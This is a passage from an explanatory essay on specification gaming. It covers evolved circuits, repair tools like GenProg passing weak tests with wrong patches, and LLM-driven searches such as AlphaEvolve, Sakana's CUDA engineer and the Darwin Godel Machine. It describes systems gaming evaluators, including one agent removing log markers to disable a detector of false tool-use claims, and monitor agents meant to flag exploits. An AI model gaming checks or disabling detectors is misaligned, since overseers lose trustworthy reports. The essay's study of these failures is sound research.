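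fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

The first part, a, was the amplitude of the output. Layzell had found that transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, so rewarding oscillation alone left selection with no differences in fitness to act on. To get the search started, he rewarded any output, even noise. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewarded steadiness, and the final factor rewarded an average frequency f close to the target. The constant k converted frequency into voltage. A circuit that averaged 24 kHz, with readings between 23 and 25 kHz, would score 0.92 × 24 = 22.08 out of a possible 25 for the frequency part, or about 88%.

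Each test used 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, so it covered only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. An oscilloscope showed that some of the other high-scoring circuits had weak output with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of oscillating. The signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well.

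Layzell had not supplied an aerial, so the circuits used the metal tracks on the printed circuit board as one, connected to an open switch with an extremely high resistance. The circuits were so sensitive that the output voltage of many that did not oscillate rose when someone brought a hand close.

The signals were weak, but this lowered the circuits' fitness only slightly. The instruments converted the target frequency to 3 volts, so a perfect frequency reading was worth 3 points if fitness was in volts. On that scale, a genuine oscillator with an amplitude of 100 millivolts would score 3.10, while an equally steady radio signal of 30 millivolts would score 3.03. Layzell had given no credit for frequencies at or below 60 Hz, to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, but this did not exclude signals from the nearby computers. Longer tests might have exposed the fluctuations,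 and a shielded room would have blocked the signals.

Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio because it was a sensor that nobody had designed. Other circuits were inconvenient. Some used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Others stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Another measurement flaw appears in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a Bell Labs paper on oscillators evolved on reconfigurable chips. These met the fitness goal by running at a multiple of the target frequency. Sampling a signal too rarely makes certain frequencies indistinguishable, an effect called aliasing. At 4,000 samples a second, for example, a 3 kHz oscillation can produce the same readings as a 1 kHz one. Layzell avoided aliasing by measuring frequency with a dedicated electronic converter, but the converter could not show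 where a signal came from.

The best-known evolved circuit is harder to classify. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. Each design was scored by its performance on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections a computer can rewrite. After 5,000 generations, the search found a circuit that did the task perfectly without the clock or timing components an engineer would have used. It worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that chip. Some parts of the chip had no connection to the main circuit, yet performance fell when Thompson disabled them, probably because they affected the circuit electromagnetically.

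Thompson deliberately let the search go beyond conventional design, and the circuit did distinguish the two signals. Lehman and colleagues discuss it among the legitimate solutions. But a manufacturer who wanted a design to put on thousands of chips would regard the circuit as an exploit of a test that used only one. Scoring every design on several chips at several temperatures would make reliability part of the task, though it would require many more measurements.

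### A learned copy of a game

When a simulator is a trained neural network, search can exploit the network's errors. *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a network that imitates a version of the game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They trained a controller inside this imitation using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its random perturbations. The controller learned to extinguish fireballs, which is impossible in the real game. When the imitation's randomness was set very low, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Controllers trained at that setting usually got a perfect score of 2,100 in the imitation but did worse than random play in the real game.

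*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, reports that more randomness helped to prevent such exploits. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) extended the idea by randomly altering the imitation as the controllers played, which made them very unlikely to meet the same sequence of errors twice.

### Reaching a bug without a slope

A program could in principle calculate slopes through much of Ha and Schmidhuber's neural network, but CMA-ES used only the scores. In several other cases, a slope would have been useless or misleading. In Feldt's simulator, slightly more force should have meant more stress and a lower score, until the number became too large and rolled over. A method that started from a gentle landing and followed the slope would have moved away from the bug. An evolutionary algorithm only had to try a program that braked extremely hard. A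 random starting population could easily contain one, which may be why Feldt saw nearly perfect scores so soon.

A search that tries enough candidates will probably find even rare bugs. If one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug, and each try is independent, the chance of finding it in n tries is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That is about 3% for 300 candidates but 95% for 30,000, or 100 generations of 300. Real generations are not independent, since each descends from the last, but selection usually concentrates the search around whatever has scored well. The same reasoning applies to language models that write programs and to reinforcement learning agents, because they too can trigger a bug by trying something. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of trained agents that broke the intended limits of their environments.

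The search also has to retain what it finds. Layzell's algorithm always copied its best circuit unchanged into the next generation, so it could not lose a lucky discovery. The evolution strategy that played Q\*bert took a weighted average of 50 perturbations, and its formula gives the best one only about 8% of the weight. The weights depend on rank, so a game worth a million points counted no more than one that came first by a single point. One lucky game would therefore have changed the network only slightly. The search probably retained the exploit only once many similar networks could trigger it, which may help explain why two of the three training runs missed it.

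Other bugs allowed gradual progress. A swimmer that twitched a little faster gained a little more false energy, and a soft robot with slightly fewer cells got a slightly longer time step. Selection could build on these improvements over generations without calculating a gradient, but it could also get stuck. In the Atari game Seaquest, most of the runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues settled on a submarine that dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen. Surfacing for air would have allowed much longer games, but the search did not find a network that did it.

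## How often does it happen?

Calculating how often search games its objective requires knowing how many searches researchers ran and how many ended in an exploit. Collections of anecdotes record some of the exploits but not the total number of searches. In automated program repair, however, researchers kept enough records to measure how often a perfect score was misleading.

### What the collections can show

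Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions sent in reply to a call on digital-evolution mailing lists. Researchers whose stories were chosen became co-authors, but those whose experiments had gone as planned had little reason to reply. Some of the 32 stories are also not about exploits, because two of the collection's four categories cover solutions that were better than researchers expected and results that resemble ones found in nature.

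Other biases lead to undercounting. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat an exploit as an obstacle, so they fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the second version, leaving no record of the exploit in the literature. Exploits can also go unnoticed. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, for example, evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed the safe objects in every generation, so that a network had to learn them during its own lifetime. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The experiment had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had just earned it a reward. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order. They had become suspicious because the networks were so sparse, and a network that used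 the same trick but had a few hundred idle connections might well have been mistaken for a good learner.

Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". They may be right, but they based this on their long experience and did not count cases.

The 2026 sequel by Dharna and colleagues contains 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. The scientists involved gave new first-hand accounts of 16 of them, and the rest came from interviews, papers and other public sources. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see if a model will deceive or blackmail someone. This makes the anecdotes better evidence of what happens in ordinary research, but people still chose them because they were surprising. Like the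 earlier collection, this one includes successes, such as AlphaGo's 37th move.

Dharna and colleagues also write that models trained with reinforcement learning are "exceptionally prone" to hacking their objectives. Their anecdotes cannot establish this, because comparing how prone models are requires knowing how many experiments were run. If one field produced 32 anecdotes from 10,000 experiments and another produced 26 from 1,000, the second would have fewer anecdotes but a higher rate, 2.6% against 0.32%. Swapping the numbers of experiments would reverse the ranking. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the fields probably also differ in how closely researchers watch their results and how much they enjoy sharing anecdotes.

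Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the 2026 collection, keeps a public list of specification gaming examples and takes submissions from readers. An example reaches the list only if somebody notices it, recognises it as gaming and submits it. Counting the entries for each method would therefore mostly measure how many people both use the method and read about AI safety.

The collections are more useful for showing how varied the exploits are, which helps anyone trying to anticipate the next one.

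### Evolving repairs for broken programs

An automated repair tool takes a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and searches for a change that makes the program pass them all. Passing the tests is a proxy for what the user wants, which is a program that works, including on inputs nobody thought to test. Repair suits a study of gaming because the tools save their patches, and anyone can later run those patches on new tests.

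GenProg, the best-known evolutionary repair tool, starts by finding which parts of the program run during the failing tests, since the bug is probably there. It then creates a population of random patches. Each patch can delete code or copy in code from elsewhere in the program, on the theory that a programmer who made a mistake in one place has probably done the same thing correctly in another. GenProg applies each patch, runs the tests and uses a weighted count of the tests passed as the patch's fitness. Evolution continues until a patch passes every test or time runs out. Because the search is random, users typically run it several times.

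Lehman and colleagues, including two of GenProg's developers, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, tell three stories about GenProg. In the first, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes sorted incorrectly. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a patch that made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

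In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores, though they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, which all the candidates shared, and with the files missing, the test function gave every candidate a perfect score. Giving each candidate its own copy of the files would have kept the deletion from affecting the other candidates' scores.

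In the third story, researchers had limited processor time to stop runaway programs, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program does no computation, so these programs never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in all these cases. Later re-examinations of GenProg's main results were much less encouraging.

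### How many patches repaired the program?

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real C programs, including the PHP language, the image library libtiff and the web server lighttpd. Similar success was soon reported for two other tools on the same defects. RSRepair, which tries patches at random, reportedly fixed all 24 its developers attempted, and AE, which searches in a fixed order, reportedly fixed 54 of the 105.

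Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked these claims in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They downloaded and applied the patches, rebuilt the programs and compared the output on every test with the correct output. They called a patch "plausible" if it passed all the tests the tool had used. They then examined whether each plausible patch was correct, meaning that it eliminated the defect. For each one they judged incorrect, they wrote a new test that it failed, so that readers would not have to rely on their judgement.

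The table counts defects. A defect appears in the last two columns if at least one of a tool's patches for it was plausible or correct. Kali is a tool that Qi and colleagues built for comparison.

| Tool | Method | Defects attempted | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Evolution | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | Random search | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
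| AE | Fixed order | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | Fixed order, removes functionality only | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

GenProg produced 414 patches for its 55 defects, often several for the same one. Of these, 304 failed tests they had supposedly passed, 105 passed the tests but were wrong, and 5 were correct. GenProg had therefore accepted 409 patches, or almost 99%, that did not repair the program. Among the 110 patches that did pass the tests, about 95% were wrong.

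The 304 failures passed because of faults in the evaluator. GenProg's test program tested each patch to PHP by running a PHP script on the patched copy of PHP, so a bad patch could break the script that was supposed to test it. If the script crashed, the test program discarded the part of the status code that recorded the crash, read the rest as zero and accepted the patch. GenProg had reported fixing 28 PHP defects, but only 5 of them had a plausible patch.

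For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with an exit code of 0, which normally means success, and did not check the image it produced. As a result, 137 of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted gave wrong output. Qi and colleagues call such a test a "weak proxy". They understood that libtiff's developers had written these scripts, presumably for people who were trying to make the library work and would have noticed a garbled image.

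The 105 patches that passed the tests but were still wrong had a different cause. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches amounted to a single removal of functionality, either by deleting a statement or block or by inserting a command that returned or exited early. Often only one test used the feature that contained the bug, so a patch that disabled the feature passed that test without failing any others.

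Some of these patches would have done harm. One libtiff defect was a faulty check for numbers too large to store. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole from an earlier version that let a remote attacker run code on the victim's machine. Patches to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress non-zero files. Other patches stopped a program from crashing by preventing it from releasing memory, so it would run until it had no memory left. Human programmers sometimes do this too when they can't find a better fix.

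Kali was built to test how much the more elaborate tools gained from their methods. It could force a condition to be always true or always false, insert an early return, or delete a statement. It tried these changes in a fixed order on the 500 most suspicious statements and kept a change only if the program passed every test. For each defect it patched, Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidates, while the other tools apparently had tens of thousands. Even so, Kali matched or beat all three on both plausible and correct patches. For two of its three correct patches, the human developers had also just deleted an if statement.

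GenProg's developers chose the 105 defects themselves, as a large and realistic benchmark, so it is hard to accuse Qi and colleagues of picking unfavourable cases. But according to Qi and colleagues, 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes in a program's behaviour, not bugs, so a tool sometimes had to reproduce a new feature from its tests. Some of Qi's team also worked on competing repair tools and had an interest in the outcome, but they published their tests and patches for others to check.

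### Tests that the search never saw

Another way to measure the gap is to give the repair tool one set of tests and then run the finished patch on another. If the patch passes the first set but fails some of the second, it overfits, meaning it suits the first tests better than the task they stand for.

Smith, Barr and colleagues, including Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers, did this on a large scale in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 buggy programs that students had submitted for six assignments in an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. The assignments were small tasks, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the task description, and a program called KLEE generated most of the other, choosing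 inputs that together exercised every branch of the instructor's solution.

The main experiment tested GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, a random-search tool later called RSRepair, on the 778 programs that passed at least one of the instructor's tests and failed at least one. The researchers gave each tool a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's tests and ran it 20 times on each program at each level, making 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests it had been given in 25.9% of attempts, compared with 31.1% for TrpAutoRepair. However, GenProg repaired slightly more programs at least once, 466 compared with 444.

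They then ran the patched programs on the KLEE tests, and the median GenProg patch passed 75% of them. This is a different rate from the one Qi and colleagues measured. A patch that fixes three cases and misses a fourth fails a held-out test, but it is more an incomplete repair than an exploit. The 75% figure therefore measures how far the patches fell short of what the user wanted, not how many of them disabled a feature or found a loophole.

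When a program already passed most of its tests before repair, GenProg and random search were both more likely to break behaviour that the held-out tests checked than to fix it. Either tool could therefore have made a nearly working program worse while getting it to pass its last failing test.

Patches passed more of the held-out tests when the tool had used a larger share of the instructor's tests. The source of the tests also mattered. When the researchers swapped the two sets, so that KLEE's tests guided the search and the instructor's tests checked the result, the patches did much worse, even though KLEE had supplied more tests (53 across the six assignments, compared with the instructor's 42).

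GenProg made one student's median-finding program worse when it used KLEE's tests to guide the repair. The original program returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg added a rule that returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of KLEE's six tests, with the numbers 2, 0 and 1, met that condition, and its median happens to be the third number. For 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returned 8, while the original had correctly returned 6. The original passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version passed five.

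With a different random seed and the same tests, GenProg repaired the same program by making it return the third number whenever none of the earlier rules applied. Smith and colleagues call this a reasonable solution but object that it keeps the student's faulty checks for equal numbers. Those checks are harmless, because if two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. The second patch is correct for every input. Both patches had a perfect score, and the random seed determined which one a user would get.

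Smith and colleagues also ran the held-out tests on the students' final programs. While working, the students could submit as often as they liked and see how many of the instructor's tests they passed, but not what the tests were. Their programs overfitted too, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant, even though only the students could read the assignment. The students were beginners, so the result may not hold for professionals.

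Two proposed remedies for overfitting made little difference. GenProg normally trims each successful patch to its essential changes, and its developers had suggested that this would reduce overfitting. Smith and colleagues switched the trimming off and found no significant change. They also combined several patches for the same bug into one program that returned the majority answer. When the tests were good, the patches were too similar for voting to correct their mistakes. Voting helped slightly when the tests were poor, but only with random search.

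### What random search leaves in place

The results for RSRepair help explain where the bad patches came from. Yuhua Qi and four co-authors, a different team from the one that built Kali, published it in 2014 to test whether GenProg's evolutionary algorithm contributed anything. RSRepair makes one random edit to the original program and tests the result. If a test fails, it discards the edit and starts again from the original. Its developers reported that on 23 of 24 bugs it needed fewer candidate patches than GenProg, and fewer test runs.

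The 2014 comparison of RSRepair and GenProg used GenProg's faulty test programs. Qi and colleagues (the Kali team) checked the first five RSRepair patches for each bug and found that for 14 of the 24 bugs, none of the five really passed the tests. The comparison therefore largely measured which tool got past a broken evaluator sooner. Smith and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which both tools used the same method to locate bugs and choose replacement code. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests for both tools, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for random search.

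Evolution added so little because the score barely measured partial progress. For most of GenProg's 105 defects, the broken program failed only one test. If it passed 99 tests out of 100, a perfect patch would pass 100, and there was no score in between for a partial fix. Qi and colleagues argue that evolutionary search can easily turn into random search under these conditions.

Random search still selects, however. It keeps a patch only if the patch passes every test, and this filter is enough to produce the wrong patches. Suppose that among all the patches a tool can make, W are wrong but pass every test, and C are correct. If the tool draws patches at random until one passes, the chance that it returns a wrong one is

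W / (W + C).

In this formula, the proportion of wrong answers depends only on the patches that pass the tests, not on the total number of possible patches, although a larger total makes the search slower. If 19 ways of disabling a feature pass the tests along with one correct repair, the tool will return a wrong patch 95% of the time. If the tool cannot make a correct patch, every patch it returns will be wrong.

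GenProg seems to have been unable to produce a correct patch for most of its defects, since it can only delete code and copy existing code. Fan Long and Martin Rinard, who also worked on Kali, had built another tool that could make a wider range of changes, including correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. GenProg could have made only 3 of those patches.

Qi and colleagues then tested a better filter. They corrected the faulty test programs, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on every combination of defect and random seed that had produced one. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. When they added two more tests and reran it, GenProg found no patches. In the formula, the new tests had reduced W to zero, or at least to something too small to find, but they could not increase C.

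In the cases that Lehman and colleagues describe, by contrast, closing a loophole eventually led to a good result. After Sims stopped rewarding falls, his creatures evolved to crawl and hop, because his search could produce bodies that moved that way. Fixing an evaluator stops an exploit, but something useful replaces it only if the search can produce it.

### The developers' reply

GenProg's developers accepted much of the criticism. On their page for the benchmarks, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, they thank Qi and colleagues for studying the problems in depth and point readers to the corrected test programs. In 2017 Le Goues, Yuriy Brun, Forrest and Weimer addressed several of the criticisms in a note on how to use the benchmark, and included results obtained with other test programs. The study of student programs that Le Goues and Brun had co-written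 two years earlier could also count as a reply, since it measured the risk of overfitting.

They do describe the added correctness checks as based on the Kali team's "intuitions and insights regarding desired program behavior". This is a fair point, because somebody has to decide what a program ought to do, and libtiff's developers had written down only that it should finish without an error, which GenProg achieved. But people who use an image library almost certainly care about the images, and Qi and colleagues maintain that the correct behaviour was clear for the defects in question.

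Other researchers have found the same problem in different programs and with different kinds of tool. Qi and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Durieux, Martinez and colleagues tried three repair methods, including versions of GenProg and Kali, on 224 defects in Java programs. They examined 42 plausible patches by hand and found 8 (19%) that were undoubtedly correct. In 2018 Le, Thung, Le Goues and colleagues studied tools that analyse a program to work out what conditions a repair must satisfy and then construct code that satisfies them, instead of working by trial and error. These tools' patches also overfitted. The conditions came from the tests, so a patch could satisfy all of them and still be wrong on an input that no test covered.

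In June 2025 the software-testing conference ISSTA featured Qi and colleagues' study in a talk for its most influential paper award. The study's percentages, however, reflect the tools and tests of the time. Long and Rinard's later tool Prophet, for example, learned from a large collection of human repairs which kinds of change tend to be correct, and tried those first. It produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects GenProg was tested on, compared with GenProg's 2.

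## Does it still happen when a language model writes the candidates?

GenProg could only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. In newer systems a language model writes the changes, so a candidate can contain code that isn't in its parent. These searches still keep whatever scores well, and the people running them have reported exploits much like the older ones. The new cases are harder to interpret because developers used gradients to train the model that writes the candidates.

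### A language model in place of random mutation

The best-known systems of this kind are FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model mutates the programs. The search starts with a few simple programs and puts some of the better-scoring ones into a prompt, along with any advice from the user. The model returns edited versions, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores them.

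The search accumulates programs but does not change the model's weights, so any information it gains about its evaluator must be in those programs or in the prompts built from them.

FunSearch took millions of samples from small models to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from stronger models, and it can evolve files of several hundred lines. For mathematics, it usually evolves programs that search for mathematical objects. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and is scored on that object. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects.

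### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. They also saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One such flaw arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but a computer could check it only at certain points. Suppose a function must stay positive between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) would pass because it equals 1 at all of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. In set-ups that relied on cheap language models, the system also exploited their unreliable answers.

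In a post about the project, reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, Tao describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the verification code. He mentions degenerate solutions and scoring that was too lenient on approximate ones.

The team closed some of these loopholes by making the evaluator stricter than the problem. In one problem, the score depended on how many convex polygons a set of points contained, and no three points could lie on a line. Rounding errors make this condition hard for a computer to check, so the evaluator gave a score of minus infinity to any set in which two points were very close or three formed a very small triangle. In another, the aim was to make as many lines as possible pass through as many points as possible. Rounding could make a line that narrowly missed a point count as passing through it, so the team allowed only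 points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This solved the rounding problem but ruled out some valid arrangements that cannot be built under those restrictions.

Mathematicians can also check a result by proving it, which robot designers cannot do. When AlphaEvolve found a promising construction for the three-dimensional finite-field Kakeya problem, which concerns small sets that contain a line in every direction, a second AI system wrote a proof and a third translated the proof into a form that a computer could fully verify. A construction that merely exploited a loophole in the original scoring code would have failed this check. The proofs for the four- and five-dimensional versions were harder, and the team had to check them by hand.

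When a language model writes the candidates, the results can still follow the score more closely than the request, even though the model can read what the user wants. This happened with AlphaEvolve on a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The prompt asked for a program that worked for every size of grid, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but when the team ran one of them on every size, it was optimal for only some of the others. The team had chosen the test sizes on purpose, so this is hardly an exploit.

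### Evaluators that did not count

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of an exploit, including the code. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in memory called the KV cache. With long prompts, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers write eviction policies to decide which tokens to drop. Poudel and colleagues evolved such policies using OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, and scored each policy by how well a model using it still did on a set of long-text tasks.

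Two of four searches produced policies that scored 95.6 in a test where they were supposed to drop 88% of the tokens. With nothing dropped, the score was 95.7. This looked suspicious, and an inspection showed that both policies were keeping every token. The original program had chosen the k most important tokens with this line:

`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The function `argpartition` returns the positions of all the tokens, rearranged so that the k highest-scoring ones come last. The `[-k:]` at the end selects those k. The language model left out these five characters in both evolved programs, so the policy returned the whole list. The evaluator did not check the list's length.

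Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters and reran both policies, which scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best hand-designed policy they tested scored 70.6, and a policy from another of their searches scored 84.6. They also changed the evaluator to reject any list of the wrong length, so a policy that drops nothing no longer gets a score.

The same five characters disappeared in a longer search, this time from code that was supposed to be locked. Comments in the program marked the part the language model could edit, and the line that selected the tokens was outside it. But OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention these markers, and the software did not reject edits outside them. At iteration 1,073, the search found a genuine policy that scored about 90.7. At iteration 1,264, a program that kept every token took first place with about 95.6, and the search did not retain the genuine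 policy. Poudel and colleagues went back to the earlier program and reported it as their result. A check on the length of the list would have caught this exploit too.

A scheduling benchmark had the opposite fault: it accepted lists that were too short. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies on a task in which a program must put 300 database transactions, in three batches of 100, into an efficient order. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + the total time taken). The evaluator checked that the transactions in each schedule were validly ordered, but it did not check that every transaction was included. The best program that scheduled everything had a total time of 227 and scored 4,386. Another program scheduled only one transaction from each batch, leaving out the other 297, and scored 21,277 with a total time of 46.

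This exploit allowed partial progress, unlike the missing characters in the cache policy. Another search found a program that left out about 45 transactions and scored 4,973. Each dropped transaction can save a little time, so selection could move towards an almost empty schedule in small steps.

### Kernels, logs and labels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. Sakana claimed the system could translate more than 90% of operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and make about 75% of them faster than PyTorch's own versions. The evaluator was supposed to check that each kernel gave the right answers and then time it.

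Outsiders could not reproduce the speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user pointed out the cause after looking through some of the kernels. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A kernel that skips most of its work runs very fast, so avoiding that check increases measured speed more than almost any honest improvement. Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* later described existing kernel benchmarks as having exploitable loopholes and too little variety in their tests. It introduced a stricter benchmark and used language models to screen out incorrect kernels.

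*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent is a language model plus the software that lets it use tools, and the search edits the software. In one experiment, the goal was to stop the agent from claiming to have used a tool, such as a test program, when it had not. The evaluator detected false claims using special markers that the software logged whenever the agent really used a tool. One version of the agent scored highly by removing the markers from the log, which disabled the detector, despite an instruction not to change them. Another line of descent first improved the logging, which made false claims easier to detect, and then somewhat reduced them without gaming the score.

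*ACES* (2023) describes a system that evolves programming puzzles and files them by the skills needed to solve them. In early experiments, the model that wrote a puzzle also wrote its description. When asked to combine particular skills, it sometimes wrote a simple, generic puzzle but still listed the requested skills in the description. Filing puzzles by these descriptions would have overstated their variety. The researchers fixed this by generating the description separately from the puzzle.

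Dharna and colleagues cite ACES as a case of language models manipulating a labelling system. "Manipulating" may be too strong, since a model asked for a puzzle about certain skills may just describe the puzzle it was asked for. It could also have done this on its first attempt, before any selection.

### How one inflated score takes over

An exploit does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a single attempt, because later candidates descend from it. Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), keeps five separate populations, or "islands", of up to five programs each. For 70% of new candidates, it draws the parent from the top-scoring fifth of an island's programs, which is one program when the island is full. If that program is an exploit, 70% of the island's new candidates descend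 directly from it. Those that inherit the exploit also score highly and push genuine programs out of the remaining places. After every 50 candidates, the system copies the best programs on each island to neighbouring islands, so the exploit spreads.

A faulty candidate does not need an absurd score to take over an island, because only rank matters. Vesper's task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and maximize the sum of their radii. The best valid packings scored about 2.636, so a faulty packing that scored 2.7 would take over just as surely as one that scored ten billion.

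Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a population in this state when they returned to the scheduling task in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. In the worst search, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

Vesper uses a second agent to try to prevent this. The agent reads each program after it has been scored and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The system removes suspected exploits from the pool of possible parents. Ishibashi and colleagues ran Vesper with a strong model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and a smaller one, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, with two runs per condition. The second agent flagged none of the smaller model's programs. It flagged 7.8% of the strong model's programs in one condition and 16.6% in another, where the coding agents could look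 up the results of earlier attempts.

With the second agent switched off, the strong model's searches reported scores above 10,000,000,000. Geometry rules this out. The circles' combined area cannot exceed the area of the square, so πΣr² ≤ 1, and for 26 circles this means

Σr ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

Ishibashi and colleagues afterwards discarded every score above 3 and compared the best remaining scores. For the strong model, the best valid score was 2.63599 in both conditions without detection, and 2.63599 and 2.63110 in the two conditions with it. These scores don't support their claim that detection helped that model. The smaller model did slightly worse with detection, which they attribute to the tokens used to check programs that contained no exploits.

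The searches may have found good packings before the exploits spread, since the strong model needed only about a tenth of its token budget to match AlphaEvolve's score. Discarding scores above 3 worked only because the researchers knew roughly how high a valid score could be. On a problem with no known ceiling, the second agent might be the only safeguard against returning an exploit as the answer. But that agent is part of the evaluator, and it is also a cheap language model. Georgiev and colleagues had already seen AlphaEvolve exploit unreliable answers from cheap models.

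### How much comes from the model that proposes the changes?

Random mutation uses no information about the evaluator, but a language model may have been trained on thousands of discussions of buggy tests, and its developers may have used reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded passing tests. Its weights stay fixed during the search, so no gradient adapts it to the evaluator, but it may already tend to cheat. An exploit in one of these systems is therefore weaker evidence about gradient-free search than Sims's toppling creatures are.

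Several results suggest that exploits depend heavily on the model that writes the candidates. *Darwin Godel Machine* reports that exploits were more frequent when the agent could see the functions that checked for false claims, although hiding them did not prevent the case with the log. In Vesper, two models had the same selection rules, and only the stronger one produced exploits. Dharna and colleagues argue that the abilities of modern models can "supercharge" old failure modes.

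Access to the evaluator may matter as much as ability. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenEvolve, with the same island settings and token budget as in Vesper. In OpenEvolve, the model only returned edits to a program it was shown, whereas in Vesper it worked as an agent that could read and run the evaluation code. OpenEvolve tried about 1,500 candidates per run and reached a highest score of 2.541, which is a possible value. Vesper, run without detection, tried fewer than 750 and scored above ten billion. Two runs are very few, and the systems also differ in other ways.

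Poudel and colleagues recommend using a reasoning model because they expect it to be more likely to follow a rule that the software does not enforce. The exploits they observed came from a model with its reasoning switched off. The Vesper results point in the other direction, but the two claims are compatible if stronger models obey the rules they are given and find more loopholes in what those rules don't cover.

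Some exploits can be found without knowledge of the flaw they exploit. The cache policies gamed their score because five characters were missing, and deleting code at random could have made the same change. The evaluator ignored the length of the list, so selection would have rewarded the omission even if the language model made it by accident. The leaky verifiers in AlphaEvolve could also have been exploited without such knowledge. The evolved programs search through millions of objects themselves, so an ordinary numerical search could have found the gaps between the test points. Some of these searches may have used gradients, however, so they are not clear evidence about gradient-free search.

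### What repeated selection adds

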